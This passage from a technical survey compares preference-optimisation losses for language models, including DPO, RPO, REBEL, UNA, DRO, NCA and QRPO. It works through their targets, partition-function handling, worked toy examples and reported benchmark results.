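Sun and colleagues call this the backward KL version. Apart from a constant, it equals the average DPO loss over an imaginary poll in which a share σ(s) of voters choose the first response. A scaled score gap of 0.62, for instance, has the same effect as the 65 votes out of 100 in the earlier example.

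Squared error and backward KL would produce the same gaps if a policy could fit every pair exactly. Real policies can't, so the choice of loss affects which errors remain. Under backward KL, it matters little whether a gap is 8 or 10, because both correspond to a probability above 99.9%. Under squared error, that difference matters as much as the difference between 0 and 2.

### What the losses do to the same pair

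The derivative of each loss with respect to g shows how hard a training step pushes on a pair. In this table, a positive weight widens the implicit gap and a negative weight narrows it. The squared error is halved so that its weight is simply s − g, and ODPO uses s itself as the offset:

| Implicit gap g | Scaled score gap s | DPO | ODPO | RPO | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
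| 0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.33 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 8.0 |

When the policy's gap and the score gap are both 2, RPO and squared error stop updating the policy because it already matches the scores. DPO continues to widen the policy's gap with a weight of 0.12, and ODPO does so with a weight of 0.50, which is DPO's weight at the start of training.

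When the implicit gap is 2 but the score gap is only 0.2, the policy favours the better response too strongly. RPO shrinks the implicit gap with a weight of 0.33, and squared error shrinks it more strongly, but DPO and ODPO keep widening it. An offset therefore sets only a minimum gap for each pair, whereas a target also stops the gap from growing further. With one label per pair, ODPO's loss keeps falling as the implicit gap grows, so an offset doesn't remove DPO's drift towards infinite gaps.

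Targets also make training depend more on the score. If a scorer gives two responses nearly equal scores even though one is much better, ODPO still widens the policy's implicit reward gap without limit, while RPO and squared error keep it near zero.

In the last row, RPO's weight matches DPO's to two decimal places because a score gap of 10 corresponds to near certainty that the chosen response is better, and DPO assumes complete certainty.

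### DPO and IPO as special cases

That last row is an example of a general pattern. Sun and colleagues show that several methods differ only in how they measure the error and what target they set. IPO is a variant of DPO meant to reduce overfitting, and cDPO is one for noisy labels:

| Method | Measure of error | Target for the implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Backward KL | Infinite |
| cDPO | Backward KL | log[c / (1 − c)] for every pair |
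| IPO | Squared error | 1/2 for every pair |
| Reward distillation | Squared error | The pair's score gap |
| RPO | Backward KL | The pair's score gap times η |

RPO becomes DPO as s goes to infinity, because σ(s) approaches 1 and the second half of the RPO loss disappears, leaving −log σ(g). In cDPO, c is the assumed probability that a label is correct. If c is 90%, the target for g is log 9, or about 2.2. IPO also has a finite target, so it stops increasing g where DPO would continue, but its target doesn't depend on how much better the chosen response is.

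The measure of error also affects tuning. With squared error, doubling η has the same effect on the best policy as halving beta, so a developer only has to tune one of them. With backward KL, by contrast, beta sets how much the probabilities must change to produce a given implicit gap, while η sets how close to certainty the target is.

### Why squared error can become reinforcement learning

Both kinds of target extend to a group of K responses to one prompt. For squared error, Sun and colleagues take each response's implicit reward and subtract the average implicit reward of the other K − 1 responses. They do the same with the scores, then sum the squared differences between the two results for each response. Subtracting the averages removes the partition function, just as taking the gap between implicit rewards does with two responses.

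If the policy generates these responses during training, this method is identical to REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning method from 1992 that changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. RLOO first subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so a response becomes more likely only if it did better than the others. The equivalence takes three steps:

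1. Define a response's penalised reward as its score minus its implicit reward, which is also the response's share of the KL penalty.
2. The error for each response is its implicit reward minus its score, after subtracting the averages. This is its penalised reward relative to the others, with the sign reversed.
3. The derivative of a square is proportional to the error, so a training step changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its penalised reward minus the average of the others. This is the RLOO update.

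In the toy case from the first section, the update stops at the optimum. Responses A and B score 0.8 and 0.2, and beta is 0.5. At the start there is no penalty, so the penalised rewards differ by 0.6 and the update makes A more likely. At the optimum, A's penalised reward is 0.8 − 0.215 = 0.585 and B's is 0.2 + 0.385 = 0.585, so neither response has an advantage and the update is zero.

The same calculation on a fixed dataset is supervised learning. What makes it reinforcement learning is that the responses come from the current policy.

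For backward KL, Sun and colleagues turn the K scores into shares that sum to 1, and do the same with the K implicit rewards. The weight for each response is the difference between its two shares, so it lies between −1 and 1. This bound prevents an extreme score from producing an extreme update, which can happen with squared error.

### REBEL: repeating the regression

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) also uses squared error, but applies it in rounds. In each round the current policy writes pairs of responses, a reward model scores them, and the policy learns to match the score gaps. *REBEL* measures the implicit rewards against the policy from the previous round instead of the original reference model. One response in each pair can instead come from an existing dataset.

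Each time the reference changes, the policy can move further. If the policy fitted the toy case perfectly with beta at 0.5, the probability of A would rise from 50% to 77% in the first round, 92% in the second and 97% in the third. Under the original objective, it would stay at 77%. The number of rounds therefore affects how far the policy moves as much as beta does.

Gao and colleagues prove that the best policy from T rounds falls short of a comparison policy by at most an amount on the order of

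√(1/T) + √(C × ε)

Here ε is the average squared error in fitting the score gaps. C measures how well the training data cover the comparison policy. If that policy gives some response a probability of 50% and the data source gives it 0.1%, C is at least 500. So fitting the gaps accurately is not enough if the best responses almost never appear in the data.

Their summary experiment tests the value of magnitude quite directly. They compared REBEL with an iterative version of DPO that used the same reward model but only recorded which response scored higher. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones:

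| Method | 1.4B parameters | 2.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| DPO on the original preference data | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% |

Using the size of the score gap added seven or eight points over iterative DPO. REBEL's policies had also moved slightly further from their starting models, which may account for some of the difference. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL won 78.1% of comparisons, about the same as PPO at 77.6% and RLOO at 77.9%. REBEL needs less memory than PPO because it has no value model.

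A second experiment compared REBEL and DPO on the same pairs. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. One round of REBEL gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO. But the unadjusted win rates were 41.8% and 41.6%, and the Arena-Hard scores were 34.5 and 34.0. So using the size of the score gap helped on one measure and made little difference on the other two. Two more rounds of REBEL raised the adjusted win rate to 49.7% but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 30.0, which Gao and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

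### Distillation when the preference data are skewed

Fisch and colleagues tested whether a target helps when the training data contain a misleading pattern. They trained a reward model on human preferences between Reddit summaries and used it as an oracle, whose judgements they treated as correct. The oracle relabelled every pair, and it preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs where one was at least 10% longer.

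They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time. Every label still agreed with the oracle, but the selection could make longer summaries seem better or worse than shorter ones. DPO and IPO trained on these labels directly. For distillation, Fisch and colleagues trained a new reward model on each skewed set, then trained the policy to match that model's score gaps. They measured success by the oracle's average score for the policy's summaries.

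When the longer summary won at most half of the training pairs, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). These training sets were the hardest because they conflicted with the oracle's preference for longer summaries. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the pairs, distillation from a single reward model performed best and again clearly beat DPO and IPO. The reward model had learned from the same skewed data, so it had no extra information, but its finite score gaps probably kept the policy from exploiting the length pattern as strongly as it did under DPO.

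A single reward model can still be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also developed a *pessimistic* version. It maximizes the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference model across a set of plausible reward models, after the usual KL penalty. They show that the resulting policy is the one closest to the reference model among those that are optimal for some reward model in the set. The proof swaps a minimum and a maximum, which is valid if the set also contains every average of its members.

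Suppose one scorer scores response A 0.6 higher than response B and another scores it 0.2 higher, with beta at 0.5 and equal starting probabilities. Their optimal policies would choose A 77% and 60% of the time. The pessimistic policy also chooses A 60% of the time, because it moves from the starting probabilities only as far as both scorers support. If the second scorer instead scored B 0.2 higher, some weighted average of the two scorers would rate the responses equally, so the pessimistic policy would stay at 50%.

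In practice Fisch and colleagues minimise an approximation:

the smallest distillation loss over the reward models + γ × KL(reference model ‖ policy)

The KL divergence here, weighted by the constant γ, reverses the order of the two models in the usual penalty. It is the average of log[π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)] over responses drawn from the reference model, so it becomes large if the policy assigns very low probability to responses that the reference model often generates.

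Their ensemble had five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. It was generally the best method when the full training set favoured short summaries. In those cases, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one biased towards long summaries, so the ensemble partly corrected for the skew.

This success depended on knowing which bias to correct. Fisch and colleagues built the ensemble around length because they had planted a length bias themselves. An ensemble of checkpoints from different stages of one reward model's training gave no improvement. Ordinary DPO with the extra KL penalty, but without distillation, did not outperform the distillation methods.

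With no planted bias, the differences were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a Gemini model as judge, the ensemble beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for single-model distillation and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won and lost equally often.

### An experiment with a known judge

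Losses are hard to compare on benchmarks, because a policy can learn its training preferences perfectly and still score badly on one that measures something else. Sun and colleagues avoided this by using a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth for quality, both to label and score the training data and to grade the final policies.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers. For 120,000 other prompts from real chatbot conversations, each model then wrote several responses. The response with the highest score became the chosen one and a random other response became the rejected one. The win rates below are the share of held-out prompts on which the judge preferred the trained policy to its starting model:

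| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline, two responses per prompt** | | |
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| RPO | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Squared error | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| **Online, four responses per prompt** | | |
| RPO | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Squared error (RLOO) | 77.9% | 78.5% |

Offline, RPO did no better than DPO even though it had the judge's exact scores. Their average scores were also close, with DPO raising the starting model's average by 0.22 at 8B and RPO raising it by 0.21. On a separate set of prompts from AlpacaEval, RPO was slightly ahead at 8B, 72.8% to 71.6%, and slightly behind at 70B. These results are much less encouraging than the simulation by Whitfill and Slocum, in which exact score gaps led to a 50% higher average reward.

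In this experiment, DPO had few problems that using the size of the score gap could fix. The same judge labelled the pairs and graded the policies, so no label was wrong. The chosen response was always the best of several, so DPO seldom had to learn from a poor example. Sun and colleagues also trained for only one epoch and kept the checkpoint that scored best on validation prompts, which would normally stop DPO before the gaps it learned became extreme.

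Tuning η may also have made the two losses more alike. Sun and colleagues tried η from 1 to 100 for offline RPO. If η is 30, a score gap of 0.5 becomes a target of 15, which is practically the same as DPO's infinite target. RPO can use the sizes of score gaps only if η is small enough for the targets to differ.

Squared error probably did poorly offline because it is sensitive to large gaps. At the start of training, scaled score gaps of 4 and 10 have weights of 0.48 and 0.50 under backward KL, but 4 and 10 under squared error, so a few pairs with extreme scores can dominate training. Some online squared-error runs also crashed partway through, while all online RPO runs were stable.

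But squared error did at least as well as DPO in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Fisch and colleagues. Gao and colleagues paired the best response with the worst, while Sun and colleagues paired it with a random one. The three papers also used different scorers, models and evaluations, so the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the two losses.

Online training made a larger difference than the choice between DPO and RPO. With four responses per prompt in both cases, online training raised RPO's win rate at 8B from 70.2% to 78.6%, and squared error's from 60.1% to 77.9%. Offline data contain only responses from the starting model. As the policy improves, those responses become less like its own and provide less information about its current mistakes. Online training also gets new scores from the judge throughout. That advantage disappeared when a reward model trained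 on the preference pairs replaced the judge.

In offline training, going from two to four responses per prompt changed RPO's win rate at 8B by only one point and lowered squared error's by three, so the number of responses was not the reason.

Repeating offline training with new responses brought a similar benefit. Over three rounds, the 8B model's win rate with DPO rose from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%, higher than with one round of online RPO. At 70B, offline RPO reached 90.3% after three rounds, and online RPO reached 90.1%. Later rounds also used new prompts and a new reference model, so the new responses may not explain all of the improvement. Still, two extra rounds improved DPO more than adding score gaps to the loss did in either paper's direct comparisons.

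### What a gap leaves undetermined

All of these losses depend on how likely the two responses are relative to each other, not on how likely either one is by itself. In the toy case, a target gap of 0.6 makes A 3.3 times as likely as B. If other responses are possible, the policy can meet the target by giving A 77% and B 23%, or by giving A 0.77%, B 0.23% and other responses the remaining 99%. The theorem by Fisch and colleagues rules this out only by assuming that the training pairs cover every response, but most datasets have just two responses per prompt.

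Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, blame this missing constraint for DPO's tendency to make both responses less likely. In their example, the reference model assigns 40% to A and 30% each to B and C, and B is preferred to A in the only training pair. If A and B both lose probability during training, C gains it, even though no training pair includes C.

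Their remedy is to keep the combined probability of the two responses near its starting value by adding a penalty:

λ × (log[(π(y1|x) + π(y2|x)) / (π_ref(y1|x) + π_ref(y2|x))])²

The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so Im and colleagues first adjust each probability for length. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the penalty improved AlpacaEval scores by more than 20% in relative terms and general benchmark scores by more than 9%.

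They also found that a few tokens account for much of the fall in probability. After DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5, but for the token with the largest drop in a response, the log-probability typically fell by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. The penalty mainly reduced these extreme drops.

Keeping the combined probability constant prevents a collapse, but it isn't always the right goal. In the earlier example with marks out of 10, the optimal policy raised the combined probability of A and B from 20% to 47% when they scored 9 and 8, and cut it to 4% when they scored 3 and 2. The penalty would hold it near 20% in both cases.

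## How can a single scored response be used without a comparison?

All the losses in the previous section need at least two responses to the same prompt, but a lot of feedback covers only one. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down rates one response, and an LLM judge can grade a response without seeing another. To learn from such data, a developer needs a pointwise loss.

The difficulty is that the partition function doesn't cancel when a loss involves only one response. The target for that response is

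implicit reward = score − β log Z(x)

The developer therefore has to know the last term, which acts as a *break-even score* for the prompt. The optimal policy produces a response more often than the reference model does if the response scores above break-even, and less often if it scores below. In the toy case, where A scores 0.8, B scores 0.2 and beta is 0.5, the break-even score is 0.585, so A gains probability and B loses it.

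The break-even score always lies between the reference model's average score and its best possible score, and beta determines where. In the toy case it would be 0.51 with a beta of 5 and 0.73 with a beta of 0.1. The break-even score also varies by prompt, since a score of 0.6 is good on a hard question but poor on an easy one.

### Setting Z(x) to 1

UNA leaves the term out. Wang and colleagues set Z(x) to 1, which makes the break-even score 0 for every prompt, and minimise

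(score − implicit reward)²

UNA first normalises the scores so that they and the implicit reward have similar ranges. It also accepts preference pairs, for which it uses DPO's loss, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, for which it treats the implicit reward as a prediction of the label.

Wang and colleagues derive the usual formula for the optimal policy with a constant λ in place of Z(x), then take λ = 1 as a special case. But λ can't be chosen freely, because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1, which forces λ to equal Z(x). The paper's appendix derives essentially this. Wang and colleagues also observe that Z(x) is exactly 1 if the reward has the form β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Every implicit reward has this form, which makes Z(x) the sum of the policy's probabilities. However, UNA trains the implicit reward to match a score from a person, a reward model or a judge, which generally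 doesn't have this form.

In the toy case, matching both scores would require probabilities of about 2.48 for A and 0.75 for B. They sum to 3.22, which is Z(x). No policy can do this, so training has to compromise. If A and B appear equally often in the data, these are the probabilities with the smallest squared error:

| What the developer subtracts from the scores | Targets for A and B | Best-fitting probabilities | Implicit gap |
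|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.30 |
| The average score, 0.5 | 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.53 |
| The break-even score, 0.585 | 0.215 and −0.385 | 0.77 and 0.23 | 0.60 |

Without a correction, the policy learns only half of the score gap. Subtracting the average score removes most of the error here. It would work less well with a smaller beta, because the break-even score would then be further above the average. Normalisation therefore affects what UNA learns, even though adding a constant to every score leaves the true optimum unchanged.

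With a real language model, the error takes a different form. The responses in the training data have only a tiny share of the total probability, so the policy can make all of them more likely by taking probability from other text. If the normalised scores run from 0 to 1, no target is negative, so the loss never trains the policy to make a response less likely than it was under the reference model. With a beta of 0.03, which Wang and colleagues used for scores, the target probability of a poor response that scores 0.2 is about 800 times its probability under the reference model. UNA then works partly like supervised fine-tuning on every response in the dataset, with the policy trained to imitate the better ones more strongly.

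### What UNA's experiments show

For the offline experiments, Wang and colleagues trained four models on HelpSteer2. The scores came from human raters, so these experiments don't test scores from a reward model or an LLM judge. The IFEval results were:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 13.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 |
| DPO | 26.3 | 19.6 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
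| UNA, binary labels | 26.5 | 23.0 | 26.2 | 39.6 |
| UNA, scores | 37.3 | 35.1 | 29.8 | 53.5 |
| UNA, scores and extra binary data | 51.3 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 64.1 |

Across seven benchmarks and four models, UNA with scores beat DPO in 25 of 28 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions were on hard mathematics problems. On AlpacaEval, UNA with scores raised Mistral's length-adjusted win rate from 0.3% to 8.8%, while DPO raised it to 3.7%.

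These gains are large, but the scores may not fully explain them. The search for good settings chose a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for UNA with scores and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other methods. Searching is fairer than imposing one rate on every method, but a rate six times as high probably also moved the policy further. The last row adds binary labels from a second dataset, HelpSteer3, so it isn't a fair comparison with DPO.

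The starting models matter even more, because all four were base models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Imitating reasonable answers would improve such a model on IFEval and AlpacaEval, whatever scores those answers had been given. Wang and colleagues don't compare UNA with supervised fine-tuning on the same responses, so it is unclear how much the scores added.

Leaving out Z(x) does less harm in UNA's online version. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the reason. When responses come from the current policy, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the average update. The constant pushes up every response in proportion to how often the policy gives it, and these pushes cancel because the probabilities must sum to 1.

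At the optimum of the toy case, both scores are 0.585 higher than the implicit rewards, so UNA pushes both responses up equally hard. Online, A receives 77% of these pushes and B receives 23%, and the policy does not change. In a fixed dataset with equal numbers of each response, B receives half of the pushes, which is too many, and A's probability falls back towards 64%.

So leaving out Z(x) biases offline training but only adds noise to online training. The average update in online UNA is the same as that of REINFORCE with a KL penalty and no baseline, although Wang and colleagues describe online UNA as supervised learning.

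The UNA paper compares online UNA with PPO on Qwen2 1.5B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, using the same three-billion-parameter reward model. For Qwen2, the IFEval score rose from 22.2 to 24.8 with UNA and 22.4 with PPO. For Mistral, it rose from 38.5 to 39.2 with UNA and hardly changed with PPO. Mistral's AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 10% and 11% with either method. The KL penalties were large, with betas of 30 for UNA and 10 for PPO, so neither policy was likely to change much. UNA's clearer advantage is that it needs less compute. It has no value model, and 20,000 steps on eight A100 GPUs took 6.5 hours, compared with 8 hours for PPO.

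### Learning the break-even score with a second network

Richemond and colleagues call their own method Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO). It trains a second network, V(x), to predict the break-even score from the prompt. The policy and V both learn by minimising

½ × (score − V(x) − implicit reward)²

With V fixed at 0, this is UNA's loss. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and the true break-even score give a loss of zero, and that no other pair does if the data source can produce every response the reference model can. In their proof, a loss of zero means that the policy's probability for every response is π_ref(y|x) exp([score − V(x)]/β). These probabilities must sum to 1, which happens for only one value of V(x).

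The condition on the data matters because if the only training example for a prompt is response A with its score of 0.8, V can rise to 0.8 and bring the loss to zero without any change in the policy. In practice, the same network computes V for many prompts, so it tends to learn what responses to similar prompts usually score. DRO therefore still compares responses, but they can belong to different prompts.

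If V is wrong, the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response differs from its optimal value by at most

(2/β) × the maximum over y of |error in V(x) × (1 − π(y|x) / μ(y|x))|

Here μ is the distribution that produced the data, and the error in V is the distance between V and the average of score minus implicit reward over μ. The bound is small if V is accurate or if the data resemble the policy's own responses. In the toy case with V fixed at 0, the bound is 0.60, and the largest actual error is 0.43, for response B.

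Richemond and colleagues trained two sizes of T5, an older family of language models, on UltraFeedback. They compared DRO with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels that, by their account, assumes the same Z for every prompt in a batch. With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO's responses beat KTO's 63.4% of the time for the 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% for the three-billion-parameter model.

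Part of this advantage may come from the data, because DRO received the scores while KTO received only labels for whether each score was above the batch average. The paper has no comparison with DPO.

With a second network predicting V, DRO beat the starting model 76.6% of the time after a shorter training run on the smaller model. With a single break-even score for the whole batch, it still won 72.1% of the time, so a rough estimate gave most of the benefit. Making the policy's own network predict V lowered the win rate to 55.5%. DRO therefore seems to need a separate network, which means it takes more compute than DPO.

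### Estimating Z(x) from several scored responses

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, estimate Z(x) from several scored responses to the same prompt. This requires more than one response, but nobody has to compare them or choose a winner. Their two losses, InfoNCA and NCA, both turn the K scores for a prompt into shares that sum to 1:

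wi = exp(score i / α) / [exp(score 1 / α) + … + exp(score K / α)]

The constant α has the same role as beta in the standard objective. InfoNCA is the same calculation as the K-response version of RPO, and it also has DPO as a special case. Like RPO, it does not constrain the overall level of the implicit rewards.

NCA gives each response its own target. It comes from a guessing task in which a response is equally likely to be from the optimal policy or from the reference model, and the implicit reward predicts which. The loss is the sum over the K responses of

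−wi log σ(implicit reward i) − (1/K) log σ(−implicit reward i)

The term with wi pushes the implicit reward up and the other term pushes it down. They balance when exp(implicit reward) equals K × wi, so a response should become more likely only if its share, wi, is above 1/K. Suppose four responses have shares of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. If the beta in the implicit reward is 1, their targets are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 times their original probabilities. In the toy case, with α at 0.5, the targets are 0.77 for A and 0.23 for B, which is exactly the optimum.

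NCA succeeds there because A and B are the only possible responses. In the earlier example with marks out of 10, A and B each start at 10%, and the remaining responses would all earn a 6. If NCA receives only A and B, with marks of 9 and 8 and α at 2, its targets are 12.4% and 7.6%, whereas the optimal policy gives them 29.5% and 17.9%. Marks of 3 and 2 produce the same targets, so NCA again raises A to 12.4%, even though the optimum is 2.7%. When two responses start equally likely, NCA leaves their combined probability unchanged, much as the penalty from Im and colleagues does. It needs a more representative sample to distinguish two good responses from two bad ones.

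The guarantee for NCA also assumes a beta of 1 in the implicit reward, but Chen and colleagues used 0.01 by default. With a beta below 1, the targets generally require probabilities that sum to more than 1, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, each with a GPT-4 score. GPT-4 also graded the answers on MT-Bench from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval win rates are much higher than those above because this earlier version used a weaker opponent:

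| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human preference over ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.2% | – |
| DPO, best response against a random one | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best response against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

The InfoNCA and NCA losses both beat ordinary DPO on MT-Bench and in the human comparison. But DPO did about as well in the human comparison when it used all four responses, so much of that gain may come from the additional responses rather than the scores. Using four responses instead of two also raised the average benchmark result for the two losses from 81.9 to 83.5.

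NCA had a larger advantage over DPO in reasoning, where Chen and colleagues trained on preference pairs without scores. Averaged over eight reasoning, coding and mathematics tests, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 24.5 before training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. The larger Mixtral 8×7B went from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and to 57.9 with NCA.

Since both methods had the same labels, the difference comes from the loss. On a labelled pair, NCA's loss for the chosen response is lowest at an implicit reward of log 2, or about 0.69. The loss rises if the chosen response becomes less likely than it was at the start of training. In these experiments, chosen responses became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA. Chen and colleagues suspect this matters most in reasoning, where the chosen response is often a correct solution.

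### Replacing the score with its quantile

Sampling many responses may still give a poor estimate of Z(x). *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) starts from the fact that Z(x) is the average of exp(score/β) over the reference model's responses, so Z(x) depends only on the distribution of their scores, not on their text. Responses with very high scores can dominate this average even if they are so rare that a sample will probably miss them.

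To measure the problem, Matrenok and colleagues assume that the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With a large number n of samples, the standard deviation of the estimate of log Z(x) is

√[(exp(s²/β²) − 1) / n]

If s is 1 and beta is 0.1, a useful estimate takes about exp(100) samples per prompt. The paper's figure is roughly 10⁴⁰, but exp(100) is closer to 10⁴³. The number depends on the ratio of s to beta. If s is 0.1 and beta stays at 0.1, a few dozen samples would be enough. Keeping s at 0.1 but reducing beta to 0.01 would raise the number back to exp(100).

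Their method, QRPO, avoids the estimate by changing the reward. It replaces a response's score with its *quantile*, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By definition, 30% of the responses have a quantile of at most 0.3, and the same holds for any other value. The average of exp(quantile/β) is then an integral with an exact answer:

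Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1)

This Z is the same for every prompt and every scorer. The loss is a squared error, as in DRO, but with a known constant instead of a second network:

(quantile − β log Z − implicit reward)²

The break-even quantile is 0.77 for a beta of 0.1, 0.95 for 0.01 and 0.99 for 0.001. Suppose beta is 0.1 and a developer has scored 20 responses from the reference model. A new response that scores higher than 19 of them has a quantile of 0.95, so its target probability is about six times its original probability. One that scores higher than only 10 has a quantile of 0.5, and its target probability is about one-fifteenth of the original.

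QRPO changes the reward, so it also changes the optimal policy. The new optimum resembles sampling 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and keeping the best, or the best of 11 at a beta of 0.1. Quantiles preserve the order of the responses but lose the sizes of the gaps between their scores. A response that narrowly beats everything the reference model writes has the same quantile, 1, as one that is far better. But a developer doesn't have to choose a scale for the scores, and beta has the same meaning with any scorer.

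QRPO can train on one response at a time, but it still relies on a comparison. The developer has to sample and score reference responses for each prompt in advance, though these responses can also serve as training data.

### How well QRPO works

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, and trained 225 models with each. Most of these were for chat. They used two starting models and two datasets, each with nine combinations of learning rate and beta and six kinds of training data. The data varied in whether the responses came from the dataset or from the starting model, and in whether the model first had supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The other nine models were for coding. ArmoRM scored the chat responses, and a validation set determined which model to report for each method. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates were:

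| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

Llama here is an eight-billion-parameter model with Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning, and Magpie-Air is a dataset of responses from a stronger Llama model. QRPO came first or tied for first in every column. It never led SimPO by more than three points, but it led DPO by ten points for Llama on UltraFeedback. Each method got the same number of trials, which makes this comparison more reliable than most in this field. But repeating every training run would have cost too much, so small differences may be due to chance.

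The coding experiment scored each program by the share of test cases it passed on problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. The average pass rate was 32.7% for QRPO, 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO, compared with 20.9% for the starting model. But on the validation problems, DPO and QRPO were nearly equal, at 31.7% and 31.6%. QRPO may have a small advantage over DPO on coding problems, but each set had only about 114 problems.

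QRPO's best chat results didn't depend on precise quantiles. On Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues used only one response from the reference model per prompt, so the quantile was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as that response and 0 otherwise. Targets this crude can work with squared error because the errors tend to average out over many prompts.

More reference responses helped when the training data also came from the starting model, because more samples make it easier to distinguish between responses of similar quality. They made little difference when a stronger model had written the data, because most of those responses scored higher than nearly everything the reference model produced.

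The crude targets also complicate a finding about length. Matrenok and colleagues found that, for Llama on Magpie-Air, longer responses from the trained policies tended to have higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO and REBEL. They suggest that ArmoRM's scores partly correct for length and that converting the scores to preference labels loses this correction.

That explanation fits REBEL, which uses the size of the score gap. It fits QRPO less well, because QRPO's targets in this experiment recorded only wins and losses against a reference response. REBEL also compares pairs, so avoiding pairs can't be the reason for its result. QRPO didn't always produce short answers, either. For Llama on UltraFeedback, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 65.6% to 49.8% after the length adjustment.

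Knowing Z should also let the policy learn when to make a good response more likely, and with a beta of 0.1 it did. On an offline preference dataset, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91, above the break-even point of 0.77, and gained probability during training. The rejected responses averaged 0.45 and became less likely.

But the best chat models used betas between 0.0003 and 0.003. At 0.0003, almost every response is below the break-even quantile of 0.998. With betas of 0.01 or less, both chosen and rejected responses lost probability. The policy still improved because it lowered the probability of worse responses more and shifted probability towards better text that wasn't in the data. Matrenok and colleagues warn that nothing controls where this probability goes. Some of these policies improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply. They recommend a larger beta and several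 rounds of training with new responses for models that need to do well at many tasks.

### When a judge gives only a few distinct scores

QRPO's formula for Z assumes continuous scores, but judges' scores often tie. In the extreme case where every response to a prompt receives the same score, all of them have a quantile of 1, and with a beta of 0.1 the formula sets each response's target at ten times its original probability. The correct target is the original probability, since no response scored higher than another.

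The same problem occurs when only some responses tie. In the example with marks out of 10, suppose A earns a 9, B earns an 8 and the other responses all earn a 6:

| Response | Reference probability | Quantile | Target from the continuous formula | Target with the correct Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1.0 | 100% | 40.8% |
| B | 10% | 0.9 | 37% | 15.0% |
| Others | 80% | 0.8 | 108% | 44.2% |

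The continuous formula puts the break-even quantile at 0.77 instead of the correct 0.86. All the responses have quantiles above 0.77, so the formula pushes all their probabilities up. UNA has the same error because it sets Z(x) to 1.

For scores with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues derive another formula. A developer samples responses from the reference model, counts how often each score occurs, and calculates

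Z(x) = the sum, over the possible scores, of (share with that score) × exp(quantile of that score / β)

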